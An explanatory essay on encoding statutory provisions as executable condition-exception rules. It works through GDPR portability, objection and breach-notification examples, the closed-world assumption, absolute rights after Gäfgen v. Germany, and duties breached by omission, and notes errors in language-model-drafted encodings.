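# Turning statutes into executable condition-exception rules, and the legal structures that resist it

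## How a statutory provision becomes an executable rule

Legal formalisation means translating a legal provision into rules that a computer can run. An executable version of a provision is called an encoding. It takes the facts of a case and returns a legal answer, such as that a person is a citizen or that a company may lawfully use certain data. Logicians and lawyers have written encodings by hand for more than forty years. Large language models can now draft them directly from the text of a statute, and researchers have begun to check these drafts.

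Some provisions keep almost all of their meaning when translated into executable rules, but four kinds often do not: rights that no competing interest can outweigh, duties that a person breaches by doing nothing, obligations that depend on who is acting and why, and standards that become stricter as risk increases. The cause might be the law, the rule language or the translator, and telling these apart requires some knowledge of how an executable rule works.

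Most of the examples come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's law on personal data, which has bound all member states since 25 May 2018. It governs every organisation that decides why and how to handle such data, which it calls a "controller". Controllers include banks, airlines and, as Vanberg (2018) points out in *The Right to Data Portability in the GDPR*, pizza shops.

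### The parts of a rule

Nguyen and Satoh (2026), in *PYTHEN*, present a compact notation for legal rules that borrows from the programming language Python. A Pythen rule has four fields:

- a proposition, which names the legal result that the rule defines;
- an operator, either ALL (every condition must hold) or ANY (one is enough);
- a list of conditions;
- a list of exceptions, any one of which defeats the result even when the conditions hold.

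Nguyen and Satoh illustrate it with a rule from contract law. Someone who was under age or lacked mental capacity can void a contract unless it was for necessities. In Pythen, the proposition is "contract voidable", the operator is ANY, the conditions are "minor" and "incapable", and the exception is "for necessities". Lawyers and logicians call such a rule defeasible because its conclusion holds by default but an exception can overturn it.

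"Minor" is an atom, a yes/no statement that the rule does not break down further. A drafter who wanted more detail could write a second rule that concludes "minor" from a date of birth and an age limit. When the conclusion of one rule serves as a condition or exception of another, the rules form a rule tree. The target conclusion, the legal result the user is asking about, is at the top of the tree.

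The Pythen version of the contract rule is brief, but it doesn't specify whose age matters. Its condition is just the label "minor", so the person who supplies the facts has to keep track of who that refers to. Nguyen and Satoh also write the rule in PROLEG, an older legal rule language, where the condition has variables: some person P is a minor, and P is a party to contract C.

### Article 20, worked by hand

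Article 20 of the GDPR gives a person the right to receive the data she "has provided to a controller" (*Right to data portability*, original 2016 text) in a machine-readable format and pass it on to a competitor. According to *The right to data portability (Article 20 of the GDPR)*, by Ireland's Data Protection Commission, this right arises only if the controller processes the data by automated means and on the basis of the person's consent or a contract with her.

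A language model turned this into a rule in an experiment by Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification*. The rule has four conditions under the operator ALL and one exception. With shorter names, and with the third condition split off into a rule of its own to show how a tree works, it looks like this:

```
portability_right
   ALL of:   request_made
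             data_about_requester
             consent_or_contract
             automated_processing
   UNLESS:   harms_others

consent_or_contract
   ANY of:   consent_basis
             contract_basis
```

In the test case, Sofia pays a monthly subscription for PulsePath, a fitness-tracking app. PulsePath's servers process her workout logs, and her smartwatch adds heart rate, sleep and running routes. She decides to move to a rival and asks in writing for her data in a reusable format. PulsePath offers screenshots or PDF summaries and refuses a direct transfer. The list of facts contains four atoms: `request_made`, `data_about_requester`, `contract_basis` and `automated_processing`.

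The evaluator, the program that applies rules to facts, starts at the target conclusion and works backwards.

1. It looks first for exceptions. `harms_others` is not among the facts, and no rule concludes it, so the evaluator treats it as false. The exception drops out.
2. It turns to the conditions. The operator is ALL, so each one must hold. `request_made` and `data_about_requester` are both in the list of facts.
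3. `consent_or_contract` is not in the list, but a rule concludes it, so the evaluator moves down to that rule. There the operator is ANY. `consent_basis` is absent and counts as false; `contract_basis` is present. One is enough, and the condition holds.
4. `automated_processing` is in the list. All four conditions hold, no exception does, and the evaluator returns "true".

Sofia has the right. PulsePath's refusal does not affect the result, and should not, because a company cannot extinguish a right by ignoring it. "True" here means that the right exists, whether or not PulsePath has complied.

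Suppose Sofia's logs also contain the names and heart rates of other members of her running club, and someone adds `harms_others` to the facts. On the second run, the evaluator finds the exception at step 1 and returns "false" without checking any conditions. Checking the conditions first would take longer. As Nguyen and Satoh explain, the order changes the steps taken and the explanation, but not the outcome.

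The whole tree is equivalent to one formula of propositional logic, in which ∧ stands for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not":

R = request ∧ about requester ∧ (consent ∨ contract) ∧ automated ∧ ¬harms others

Six atoms allow 2⁶ = 64 combinations of yes and no, and R is true in exactly three of them: consent alone, contract alone, or both, with the other four atoms set as the rule requires. The encoding contains no other information about portability.

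Under Article 20(4), portability must not adversely affect the rights and freedoms of others, and the Data Protection Commission reads this as a limit on how far the right extends. A lawyer would probably remove the club members' data and have PulsePath send the rest. The rule doesn't allow this partial transfer because its exception is all or nothing, so Sofia's entire request fails.

A second gap concerns what she "provided". PulsePath also computes a training-readiness score from her data. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines on the right to data portability under Regulation 2016/679, WP242 rev.01* count readings from a person's use of a device, such as heart rate, as data she provided, but exclude what the company infers from them, such as the readiness score. A request for either one produces the same atoms, and an encoding cannot distinguish cases that agree on all its atoms,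 so the rule returns yes for both.

Paragraph 3 also excludes processing that is necessary for a public task (the text is in the online copy from DATUREX, a data-protection consultancy). The generated rule leaves this exclusion out. That probably matters less, because a public authority will seldom rely on consent or contract for such a task, so the third condition will usually give the right answer anyway. Nguyen and colleagues class this encoding as one of their clean successes, which it is for the question of whether Sofia has a portability right at all.

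### Silence counts as "no"

In step 1 of the first run, nobody had stated that Sofia's request would harm others, so the evaluator assumed it would not. This is the closed-world assumption, which *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) defines as "Anything which is not known is assumed to be false."

The convention is natural for exceptions, because an official will normally treat a person as outside an exception if nobody can show that she falls under it. It is riskier where the facts may be incomplete or worded differently from the rule. Nguyen and Satoh accidentally give an example of different wording. Their sample rule for Article 17, the right to have data erased, has a condition named `consent_withdrawn`, but the matching entry in their sample list of facts is named `consent_is_withdrawn`. The two names mean the same thing, but an evaluator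 that matches labels will treat consent as not withdrawn unless someone adds a rule to connect them.

The closed-world assumption also gives "not" a second meaning. In classical negation, "not A" requires grounds for believing that A is false, whereas under negation as failure it holds as soon as every attempt to establish A has failed. The two usually give the same result, but Sergot and colleagues found a provision in which the difference decides whether a child is a citizen.

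Under section 1(2) of the British Nationality Act 1981, the law presumes that a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom was born there to a parent who was a citizen or had settled in the country, unless someone shows the contrary. The corresponding rule is that the child is a citizen if not [the child was *not* born to a qualifying parent]. Suppose that both negations are negation as failure and that nobody knows who the parents are. The program cannot establish a qualifying parent, so it concludes that the child was not born to one. The bracketed statement is then true, and the outer "not" makes the condition false. The program therefore concludes that the child is not a citizen, which is the opposite of the result the Act was meant to produce.

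The repair is to read the inner negation classically, so that only positive evidence about the parents can deprive the child of citizenship. Sergot and colleagues worked in Prolog, a programming language that had no classical negation, so they rewrote the inner statement as a positive one stating that the father and the mother are both known and neither qualifies. Even then the conclusion is provisional. If the parents are later found and do not qualify, the program has to withdraw the child's citizenship, which the Act did not provide for.

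Kowalski, a member of the same team, returned to the problem in 1989 in *The Treatment of Negation in Logic Programs for Representing Legislation*. Statutes usually give the "if" half of a definition, as in "a person is a citizen *if* such-and-such." Kowalski observed that negation as failure adds the "only if" half whether or not the drafters intended it, so a list of examples is treated as a complete list. He proposed permitting negation as failure only where someone has expressly declared the list complete. The Nationality Act contains such a declaration in section 37(4), which rules out any route to British subject status or Commonwealth citizenship other than those in the Act.

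The choice between the negations also determines who has to prove what. One machine-written GDPR rule in the collection of Nguyen and colleagues required a positive statement that each exception was absent, using eight separate atoms that included "no vital interests basis" and "no legal claims basis". The final answer was correct, but in legal practice these exceptions are treated as absent until somebody raises one.

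### From Prolog to language models

The Nationality Act project set the pattern for much later work. In the summer of 1983 one student, Fariba Sadri, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages into some 500 rules in two months, without expert legal help. Sergot and colleagues worked at a larger scale than earlier projects and kept the program close enough to the statute that a reader could compare a rule with the section it came from. They handled vague phrases such as "good character" by leaving them as atoms and giving qualified answers (Peter is a citizen, *if* he is of good character). PROLEG, which Satoh and colleagues published in 2010, added a way to represent the burden of proof. It grew out of a theory that Japanese civil courts use to decide cases on incomplete evidence, and it separates exceptions from negation as failure so that a program can track which side must prove what. Pythen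 keeps PROLEG's explicit exceptions but drops most of the Prolog.

Two other lines of work changed the shape of the rules. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko designed the programming language Catala around an observation about legislative drafting, which *Closing the Loop* (2026) takes as its own starting point: statutes tend to state a general rule and then add exceptions to it. Defeasible deontic logic added duties. Its rules have the form "premises ⇒ conclusion", and the conclusion can carry an operator: [O] for obligation, [F] for prohibition, [P] for permission. A separate ranking settles which of two conflicting rules prevails. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, take an example from Australia's consumer code for telecoms companies:

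```
complaint                     ⇒  [O] not close_complaint
complaint, customer_consents  ⇒  [P] close_complaint
```

The second rule ranks above the first, so a company must keep a complaint open until the customer agrees to close it. To prove a conclusion, the reasoner finds a rule that supports it and shows that every rule for the opposite conclusion either does not apply or loses to a stronger rule. Pythen has no operators for obligation or permission, so "must" and "may" can appear only inside a label, where the evaluator cannot reason about them.

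All of this depended on scarce labour. Sadri averaged a little over a page per working day. Horner and colleagues give an anecdotal figure of four to five pages a day for an experienced coder, who risks burnout at that pace. One recent experiment supports the figure. Language models take over writing the rules and extracting the facts from a description of a case. In the GDPR experiment that produced Sofia's case, one AI agent wrote the story, the rule tree and the list of atoms. The evaluator, an ordinary deterministic program, then computed the answer, and four more AI agents scored the whole sample, including that answer.

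Designs differ in how much of the translation the model does at once. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) translates traffic rules into Prolog in separate steps. The model first identifies who does what, under which conditions and with which exceptions, then spells out the unstated background of the traffic scene, and only then writes the logic. *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026) uses a single prompt to a customised ChatGPT-5 for everything from finding the relevant cross-references in the GDPR to producing a Prolog program for Article 6, which lists the grounds for lawful processing.

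The fact that a program runs is only weak evidence that it translates the statute faithfully. *Law And Order* (2026), a study of tax law, points out that well-formed code may implement a different rule from the one in the statute. *Closing the Loop* assumes the same, and its architecture treats the model's translation as a random process whose output still needs checking.

### Permitting too much, permitting too little

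An encoding can be unfaithful by allowing what the law forbids or by forbidding what the law allows. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (Vernie and Grabmair, 2026) compares encodings by treating each as a function that assigns yes or no to every possible case, and the same idea can define both errors precisely. Let L be the set of cases in which the law allows some conduct, and E the set in which the encoding allows it. The encoding is over-permissive if E contains a case that is not in L, and over-restrictive if L contains a case that is not in E. When a rule's conclusion is "prohibited", as in a rule on banned practices, a "yes" puts the case outside E, and the same definitions apply.

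Errors about rights need a labelling convention because they affect two parties. A program that wrongly denies a customer's portability right is too strict with the customer and too lenient with the company. The label here follows the person who holds the right, so an encoding that denies a right the law gives is over-restrictive. An encoding that invents a right is also over-restrictive, but towards the company, because it forbids a refusal that the law allows.

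A single extra condition can make the Article 20 formula wrong. In another case that Nguyen and colleagues reviewed, a customer, Nina, asked the company StrideSync for her data, and the model made "identity verified" a condition of her right. Checking identity before handing over data is sensible, but the right exists whether or not the check has been done. With that atom added, there are 128 combinations of truth values. The original R ignores the identity check and is true in six of them, while the version with the extra condition is true in only three. The three lost cases cover people with a valid claim whose identity has not yet been verified, and for them the program wrongly returns that no right exists.

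An over-permissive error from the same review involved a manufacturer, SteelForm, and the outside health provider that examined its workers. The provider could lawfully process the workers' medical data. The encoding could not distinguish the two organisations, so it also allowed SteelForm's personnel department to use the data.

A single rule can be both too strict and too lenient. Under Article 7(4) of the GDPR, one reason to doubt that consent was freely given is that a company made its service conditional on consent to data processing the service doesn't need. The model's rule in *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* treated such consent as never free and left out the words "inter alia". The legal experts objected that the pressure is a matter of degree and only one of several factors. The rule therefore rejects some consent that the law would accept. If it were the only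 rule on the subject, it would also accept consent that a company had extracted by another kind of pressure, because of the closed-world assumption.

These definitions assume that somebody knows what L contains. Engineers at the German Aerospace Center, who formalised part of Germany's road traffic act, use the term "congruence problem" for the question of whether a rule's legal and machine readings coincide (in Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer's *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms*, 2022). Horner and colleagues note that in some jurisdictions only the courts can give an authoritative reading to check against, and only for provisions that someone has litigated. Without one, experts diverge widely. Horner and colleagues cite an experiment in which three experienced coders separately encoded the same provisions of the Australian Copyright Act.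 None of their rules matched exactly, and about 3 per cent matched in meaning. After the coders agreed on a common vocabulary, between 26 and 53 per cent did.

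## Absolute rights and narrow exceptions

Human rights lawyers classify rights by what can limit them. A state may restrict a qualified right to protect other interests. For example, Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights lets a state restrict free expression if a law provides for it and the restriction is necessary in a democratic society for an aim such as public safety. An absolute right cannot be restricted once a case falls within its scope. The usual example is Article 3 of the Convention, which prohibits torture and inhuman or degrading treatment or punishment. According to REDRESS's *Practice Note 1* (2021), a guide to the law against torture, this prohibition allows no restrictions, limitations or derogations, even in war.

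A derogation is a temporary suspension of a right. Article 15 of the Convention lets a state derogate from most rights during a war or another emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but not from Article 3. Rights that a state cannot suspend in this way are called non-derogable, but they are not necessarily absolute. The right to life is non-derogable (apart from deaths in lawful acts of war), yet Greer (2015) points out in *Is the Prohibition against Torture, Cruel, Inhuman and Degrading Treatment Really ‘Absolute’* that police may kill a kidnapper if they have no other way to rescue the hostage. In a rule tree, a derogation would switch off a whole rule for a period, whereas an exception defeats the rule in a single case, and the rule for Article 3 must allow neither.

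The leading case is the European Court of Human Rights' *Gäfgen v. Germany* (2010). In September 2002 Magnus Gäfgen, a law student, abducted 11-year-old Jakob von Metzler in Frankfurt and collected a ransom. After the police arrested him, they feared that the boy was dying, and a senior officer ordered a subordinate to threaten Gäfgen with torture unless he revealed where Jakob was. Gäfgen told them ten minutes later, but Jakob was already dead. The Court held that the threat was inhuman treatment and that even the aim of saving a child could not justify it. Smet (2020) quotes the central passage: "Being absolute, there can be no weighing of other interests against article 3."

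### Why an empty exception list is not enough

An absolute right looks like the easiest kind to encode, because the drafter can simply leave the exceptions blank:

```
treatment_prohibited
   ANY of:   torture
             inhuman_or_degrading
   UNLESS:   (none)
```

On the facts of Gäfgen's case, `inhuman_or_degrading` is true and the evaluator returns "true". But the user may ask about a conclusion higher in the tree:

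```
officer_must_not_act
   ALL of:   treatment_prohibited
   UNLESS:   life_at_risk
```

The evaluator finds the exception `life_at_risk` and returns "false" without reaching the prohibition. The empty list protected the right only against exceptions in its own rule. A drafter could make this mistake innocently, because criminal codes often have a general defence of necessity, and someone encoding that defence for all offences at once may not be thinking about Article 3.

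Defeat can also come from a separate rule with the opposite conclusion. In the notation of defeasible deontic logic, with [F] for a prohibition and [P] for a permission:

```
r1:   threat_is_inhuman  ⇒  [F] threaten
r2:   life_at_risk       ⇒  [P] threaten
```

*An Experimental Analysis of the Legal Coding Process* (Cristani, Governatori and colleagues, 2025) treats an explicit permission as an exception to an obligation or prohibition. When a prohibition and a permission both apply, the reasoner can therefore prove the prohibition only if its rule ranks above the permission rule.

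Most norms should give way to other rules in some circumstances. *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning* (Piazza and Sabatini, 2025) uses an example from Plato, in which people should return what they have borrowed, but not a weapon whose owner has since gone mad. An absolute right, by contrast, must be immune from defeat. Ranking the rule that states the right, r1, above a conflicting rule, r2, protects it only against r2. For full immunity, r1 must rank above every rule that would permit or require the prohibited act, including rules added later, so the drafter has to impose this requirement on the whole rule base.

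Defeasible logic also has strict rules, whose conclusions follow whenever their premises hold. Making r1 strict helps only if its premise is established just as firmly, and whether a threat is "inhuman" is often the point in dispute.

Pythen has no ranking between rules, so immunity depends on how the tree is structured. A drafter can test for it by listing every combination of facts in which the right applies and checking that the target conclusion is true in all of them. The two rules above use three atoms, so there are eight combinations. The prohibition applies in six of these, but `officer_must_not_act` is true in only three. The test fails in the other three, where a life is at risk.

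### Two objections under the GDPR

The same mistake can arise in a more ordinary setting. Article 21 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) lets people object to several kinds of data processing, and the rules for two of them differ sharply. Under paragraph 1, a person can object on grounds relating to her own situation when a controller relies on a public task or "legitimate interests" to process her data. The controller must then stop unless it needs the data for legal claims or demonstrates compelling grounds that override her interests, which is a balancing test. Negation as failure suits this provision because a controller that demonstrates nothing must stop processing. While the two sides' grounds are under review, Article 18 lets her have the processing restricted, and a yes-or-no answer about the objection does not represent this interim position.

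Under paragraphs 2 and 3, a person can object at any time, without giving a reason, to the use of her data for direct marketing, and the controller must then stop. These paragraphs contain no exception for the controller's interests, however compelling.

This wording is still in force. The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus, but the member states agreed their position only on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reported the next day that negotiations on a final text were still ahead (*EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

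Article 17, on erasure, preserves the difference between the two objections. An objection under Article 21(1) is a ground for erasure only if the controller has no overriding legitimate grounds, while an objection to marketing is a ground for erasure whether or not such grounds exist. Article 17(3) lists exceptions to erasure, including freedom of expression, legal obligations and legal claims.

The Article 17 rule that Nguyen and Satoh published for Pythen has five alternative conditions, one of which is the atom `object_to_processing`. This atom covers both objections to marketing and other objections, so a drafter cannot apply the overriding-grounds test correctly. If she omits the test, every objection triggers erasure, even when the company has overriding grounds to keep the data. If she includes it, the company can weigh its own interests against an objection to marketing, which the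 law forbids.

The facts that Nguyen and Satoh supply contain a more precise entry, `objection_to_direct_marketing`. As with the mismatched consent labels, someone has to write a rule linking it to `object_to_processing`. The obvious rule treats any objection to direct marketing as an objection to processing, which removes the distinction between them.

A company makes a more serious error if it also uses the erasure tree to decide whether it must stop marketing. Suppose Elena buys running shoes online and later objects to the shop's advertising emails. Tax law requires the shop to keep her invoice. The list of facts contains `object_to_processing` and, from Article 17(3), `legal_obligation`.

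1. The evaluator checks the exceptions first and finds `legal_obligation`.
2. It returns "false" for the whole tree.
3. The shop's software takes this to mean that the objection has failed, and the emails continue.

Under this encoding, the shop can continue advertising to Elena because it must keep a receipt. The encoding is over-permissive if the target conclusion is "the shop may send advertisements", and over-restrictive if it is "Elena has a right to make them stop".

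The repair is to separate both the objections and the results:

```
stop_marketing
   ALL of:   objects_to_marketing
   UNLESS:   (none)

stop_other_use
   ALL of:   objects_on_personal_grounds
             public_task_or_interests
   UNLESS:   overriding_grounds
             legal_claims

erase
   ANY of:   stop_marketing
             stop_other_use
             other_erasure_ground
   UNLESS:   article_17_3_exception
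```

Elena's objection now makes `stop_marketing` true regardless of the other listed facts. The exceptions in `erase` can defeat erasure, but an exception affects only the rules above it, so `stop_marketing` still holds. The shop therefore keeps the invoice but stops the emails.

Even the right to object to marketing is not absolute in the way Article 3 is. Article 23 of the GDPR allows EU or national legislation to restrict all the rights in Articles 12 to 22, including this one, if the restriction is necessary and proportionate and respects the essence of fundamental rights. The encoded marketing rule must therefore rank above any reason the shop can offer but below a valid legislative restriction.

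### Exhaustive lists, examples and exceptions for one purpose

An empty exception list can mean that the law has no exceptions or that nobody has entered any yet. A program using the closed-world assumption treats both cases alike, so Kowalski wanted an express declaration that a list is complete before a program relies on it.

A statute's wording can show whether a list of conditions is complete. Article 6(1) of the GDPR makes processing lawful "only if" at least one of six grounds applies, so a program can safely treat anything else as unlawful under that paragraph. Article 6(4) lists five factors for controllers to consider before they reuse data for a new purpose, but introduces them with "inter alia", so other factors may count too. Article 23(1) has a closed list of ten headings for the aims that can justify a restriction, but one heading is open-ended. It covers "other important objectives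 of general public interest" and names economic and financial interests only as examples.

For an open list, the drafter can add an atom such as `other_important_objective` and leave a person to decide when it is true. Without this atom, the program would reject restrictions that the law accepts. Article 17(3) is a closed list, so adding a similar catch-all there would let a company refuse erasure for reasons that the article does not recognise.

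Exceptions also have limits, which short labels tend to omit. The legal-obligation exception covers only duties under EU or member-state law, so an order under another country's law is not enough. The research exception applies only where erasure would probably make the research impossible or seriously impair it. If the atom is just `research`, any research project will defeat the erasure request. Experienced readers can disagree about such limits, and language models have given conflicting answers about an exception in the EU's AI Act.

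Every exception in Article 17(3) applies only "to the extent that" the processing is necessary for the listed purpose. The shop's tax duty justifies keeping Elena's name on the invoice, but not the browsing history that the shop collected to choose advertisements for her. In a language with variables, the drafter can attach each exception to a particular set of data and purpose. In Pythen, she can instead run the tree separately for the invoice and the browsing history, with different facts each time. The rule for marketing objections also needs to specify the purpose, because Elena's objection stops the advertisements but doesn't prevent the shop from using her address to deliver her shoes.

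### Whether any right is absolute in practice

Immunity is worth encoding only if the law grants it, and Greer argues that even Article 3 is only "virtually" absolute. Jakob, the kidnapped child, also had a right not to suffer inhuman treatment. If his right conflicted with Gäfgen's, Greer reasons, they could not both be absolute, and one had to be an exception to the other. He would give priority to Jakob's right because Jakob suffered more and Gäfgen, his kidnapper, had created the crisis.

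The exception he proposes is narrow. Among other things, the suspect's involvement must be beyond reasonable doubt, there must be no reason to think the victim is dead, every other reasonable option must have failed, and the police may only threaten torture. The officers must also stand trial afterwards, though a court could be lenient or impose no punishment if the threat led to a rescue. A drafter could write all this as one exception with several conditions under ALL.

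Mavronicola (2017), in *Is the prohibition against torture and cruel, inhuman and degrading treatment absolute*, argues that Jakob's and Gäfgen's rights did not conflict. Gäfgen violated Jakob's right and the police violated Gäfgen's, so the two rights bound different people. The state also had a duty to take reasonable measures to protect Jakob, such as searching for him and questioning the suspect, but that duty never extended to torturing anyone.

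Mavronicola's argument can be expressed simply in deontic logic. An obligation to protect the child is consistent with a prohibition on threatening the suspect. The two conflict only if someone adds a rule that protecting the child requires the threat, and she argues that the law contains no such rule. Her account therefore doesn't need a priority ranking, whereas Greer's uses one to decide the case.

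Mavronicola's position describes current European law better. Greer himself reports that all 23 judges who heard the case, across two hearings, accepted that the right has no exception. An encoding with his exception would therefore allow conduct that the Court has held unlawful. His better point is that Article 3 does not use the word "absolute", and that some national constitutions contain similar prohibitions that are not absolute. A translator, whether a person or a language model, therefore cannot learn from the text alone that the empty list of exceptions is complete, and has to consult the case law.

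The danger to Jakob was legally relevant to the officers' punishment. A German court convicted them but gave them suspended fines. Most of the European judges accepted the danger to Jakob as a mitigating circumstance, although the Grand Chamber, the Court's highest formation, considered the punishment too light. `life_at_risk` therefore belongs in a tree about the officers' sentence, not in one about whether the state breached Article 3. Similarly, the shop's duty to keep Elena's invoice matters for erasure but not for marketing.

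### Balancing through the definition

Even a prohibition with no exceptions covers only what counts as torture or inhuman or degrading treatment. Mavronicola accepts that the meaning of these terms remains open to debate. Greer mentions that this could have changed the result in Gäfgen's case, because a court might have held that a ten-minute threat caused too little suffering to be inhuman, though it might still have been degrading. In *Jalloh v. Germany*, four years before the *Gäfgen* judgment, the Court considered the seriousness of a suspected drug offence when deciding whether forcing a man to vomit up evidence had breached Article 3.

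Suppose a drafter breaks down the atom from the earlier tree:

```
inhuman_or_degrading
   ALL of:   severe_suffering
   UNLESS:   life_at_risk
```

The prohibition itself still has no exceptions. But in any case that falls short of torture, the rules now reduce to this formula:

prohibited = severe suffering ∧ ¬life at risk

The competing interest defeats the right just as it did when the exception was higher up. The earlier test for immunity doesn't detect this, because the target is still true whenever `inhuman_or_degrading` is true. A better test changes only `life_at_risk` and checks whether the answer ever changes, which it never should for an absolute right.

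The drafter still has to know which facts can legitimately affect the definition. Smet recalls a class in which Manfred Nowak, then the UN's Special Rapporteur on Torture, asked whether it was torture for a policeman to shoot a fleeing suspect in the leg, or to put out a cigarette on the hand of a suspect in custody. Nowak wanted his students to see that the victim's powerlessness may matter at least as much as the physical injury. In *Bouyid v. Belgium*, which Smet thinks may prove more influential than *Gäfgen*, the Court found that even a slap was a serious attack on a person's dignity, partly because he was under police control, and held that his provocative behaviour was irrelevant. The drafter can therefore let an atom for police custody change the answer, but not one for provocation.

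If `inhuman_or_degrading` remains a single atom, interests can be balanced before the evaluator starts, when an official or a language model supplies the facts. Nguyen and colleagues report that generated encodings of absolute rights tended to balance interests where the law does not allow it, but checking the rule tree alone would not reveal balancing that happens earlier. To find it, a tester would have to submit the same account of the threat twice, once with a child in danger and once without, and compare the values returned for the atom.

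## Duties that are breached by doing nothing

The threat to Gäfgen and the shop's emails to Elena were events, so anyone describing those cases would mention them. People can also break the law by doing nothing, which is harder to detect for a program that reasons from a list of facts. No case description lists everything people left undone, so the breach itself may be missing from the facts.

Article 33 of the GDPR creates a duty of this kind. A controller that suffers a "personal data breach", such as the theft or loss of customer records, must notify the data protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. It need not do so if the incident is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If it takes longer than 72 hours, it must give reasons for the delay. Below, "leak" means the incident and "breach" means a failure to perform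 a duty.

The deadline and the threshold may both change. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would extend the deadline to 96 hours and require notice only when a leak is likely to result in a high risk. The EU's data protection bodies supported both changes in February 2026, according to the conference slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. In May, a compromise draft from the Council of the EU (2026) went back to 72 hours but kept the higher threshold. Neither change is law yet, so the 72-hour deadline and the lower threshold still apply.

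The new threshold would also change the structure of the rule. Low risk is an exception in the current text, so when a program has no information about the risk, the default result is that the company must notify. The proposed text makes high risk a condition, so the default would be that the company does not have to.

### Three encodings of Article 33

Suppose that at 9:00 on Monday PulsePath, the fitness app, learns that an intruder has copied its customers' heart-rate records. Its 72 hours end at 9:00 on Thursday. A drafter could write the duty in three ways:

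```
breach_A
   ALL of:   aware_of_leak
             failure_to_notify
   UNLESS:   risk_unlikely

breach_B
   ALL of:   aware_of_leak
   UNLESS:   notified
             risk_unlikely

breach_C
   ALL of:   aware_of_leak at time t
             now is later than t + 72 hours
   UNLESS:   notified between t and t + 72 hours
             risk_unlikely
```

In Version A, someone must state the failure as a fact. Version B uses negation as failure, so PulsePath is in breach unless the facts include a notice. Version C checks for a notice within a particular period, which requires a language with variables and times. A drafter using Pythen would have to supply ready-made atoms such as `notified_in_time` and leave the date arithmetic to a person or another program.

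The table gives the answers when PulsePath knows of the leak, nobody has shown that the risk is low, and nobody has entered `failure_to_notify`.

| Situation | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is Friday and the file does not mention a notice | no breach | breach | breach |
| PulsePath sent its notice on Friday, a day late | no breach | no breach | breach |
| It is Tuesday and PulsePath has not sent a notice | no breach | breach | no breach |

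Version A clears PulsePath every time, because it relies on whoever lists the facts to have already done the legal reasoning. Version B accepts a notice no matter how late, and puts PulsePath in breach two days before the deadline. Version C correctly handles the late notice and the deadline that hasn't passed yet. For the file that doesn't mention a notice, its answer is right only if PulsePath didn't send one.

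Even version C simplifies Article 33. The 72 hours are an outer limit, so a company that had everything ready on Monday afternoon but waited until Thursday morning may have delayed unduly, even though it would satisfy the rule. Conversely, the words "where feasible" can excuse a late notice. A drafter can add one atom for undue delay and another for feasibility, but a person will have to decide when each is true.

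An answer of "no breach" on Tuesday is also ambiguous, because the company may have already notified or may still have to. Software that reminds people of deadlines must distinguish these cases. The answer can change to "breach" without any new event, because Thursday morning has passed. The evaluator therefore needs the current time as one of its facts, and a stored answer needs a timestamp.

### Doing something once and keeping it so

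Notifying an authority is an achievement duty, in the terminology of Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*. A duty is in force for some interval of time, and an achievement duty requires its content to hold at least once in that interval. A maintenance duty requires its content to hold at every moment. If the duty is in force from s to e, and p(u) means that its content holds at time u, then:

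- a person meets an achievement duty if p(u) is true for some u from s to e;
- a person meets a maintenance duty if p(u) is true for every u from s to e.

Prohibitions fit the second pattern. After Elena objects to marketing, the shop must not send her advertisements at any time after that. Some positive duties fit it too. If a contract obliges a clinic to keep its patient records encrypted, an hour without encryption is a breach, even if the clinic encrypts them again afterwards. An encoding that only checks whether the atom `encrypted` was ever true would miss that breach and be over-permissive.

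The two kinds of duty need opposite kinds of evidence. A single receipt proves that PulsePath notified the authority in time, but proving a breach requires ruling out a notice at every moment between Monday and Thursday. In Elena's case, one email proves the breach, while proving compliance requires a complete record. So if the facts contain no notices and no emails, then under the closed-world assumption, PulsePath is in breach and the shop is not.

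### Duties that arise from a breach

PulsePath has to explain its delay only because it missed the 72-hour deadline. Logicians call this a contrary-to-duty obligation, a duty that applies when someone has breached another duty. Governatori distinguishes compensatory obligations, where performing the second duty makes up for breaching the first. The outcome is then legal, though worse than if the person had complied from the start.

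Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, use the example of an invoice. The customer must pay within seven days, or failing that pay 5 per cent interest, or failing that pay 10 per cent. If each step is a separate rule, a customer who eventually pays with 10 per cent interest has broken two rules and counts as non-compliant, although the contract provided for what she did. They put the steps in one rule instead, joined by an operator ⊗ that means roughly "or failing that":

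```
invoice  ⇒  [O] pay_within_7_days ⊗ pay_5%_interest ⊗ pay_10%_interest
```

The customer now complies, to a lower degree, by doing what the last step requires.

This operator would be wrong for Article 33. If the rule were `notify_in_72_hours ⊗ notify_late_with_reasons`, PulsePath could comply by sending a late notice with any excuse, whereas the article allows a late notice only where an earlier one was not feasible. Governatori recognises that a duty triggered by a breach does not always compensate for it. The wording seldom makes clear whether it does, so the drafter has to decide for each provision.

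Penalties raise the same difficulty. Governatori and colleagues also use ⊗ to represent an Australian ban on conducting credit business without a licence, with a civil penalty of 2,000 units as the second step. Under their definition of compliance, an unlicensed lender who pays the penalty has still complied with the law, but to a lower degree. A regulator would be unlikely to agree, because the penalty punishes the breach rather than permitting it.

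### What ordinary temporal logic gets wrong

Duties with deadlines could also be written in linear temporal logic, which engineers have long used to check how hardware and software behave over time. In this logic, F p means that p holds now or at some later point, and G p means that p holds now and at every later point. The duty to notify might then be written as "F notify".

Governatori objects that this formula describes what PulsePath will do, not what it must do. If PulsePath never notifies, "F notify" is false, but a duty still exists after someone breaches it, and other duties may depend on it. Prohibitions have the same problem. If G¬A stands for a ban on A, a rule that starts "if there is a ban on A and A happens" can never apply, because G¬A and A contradict each other.

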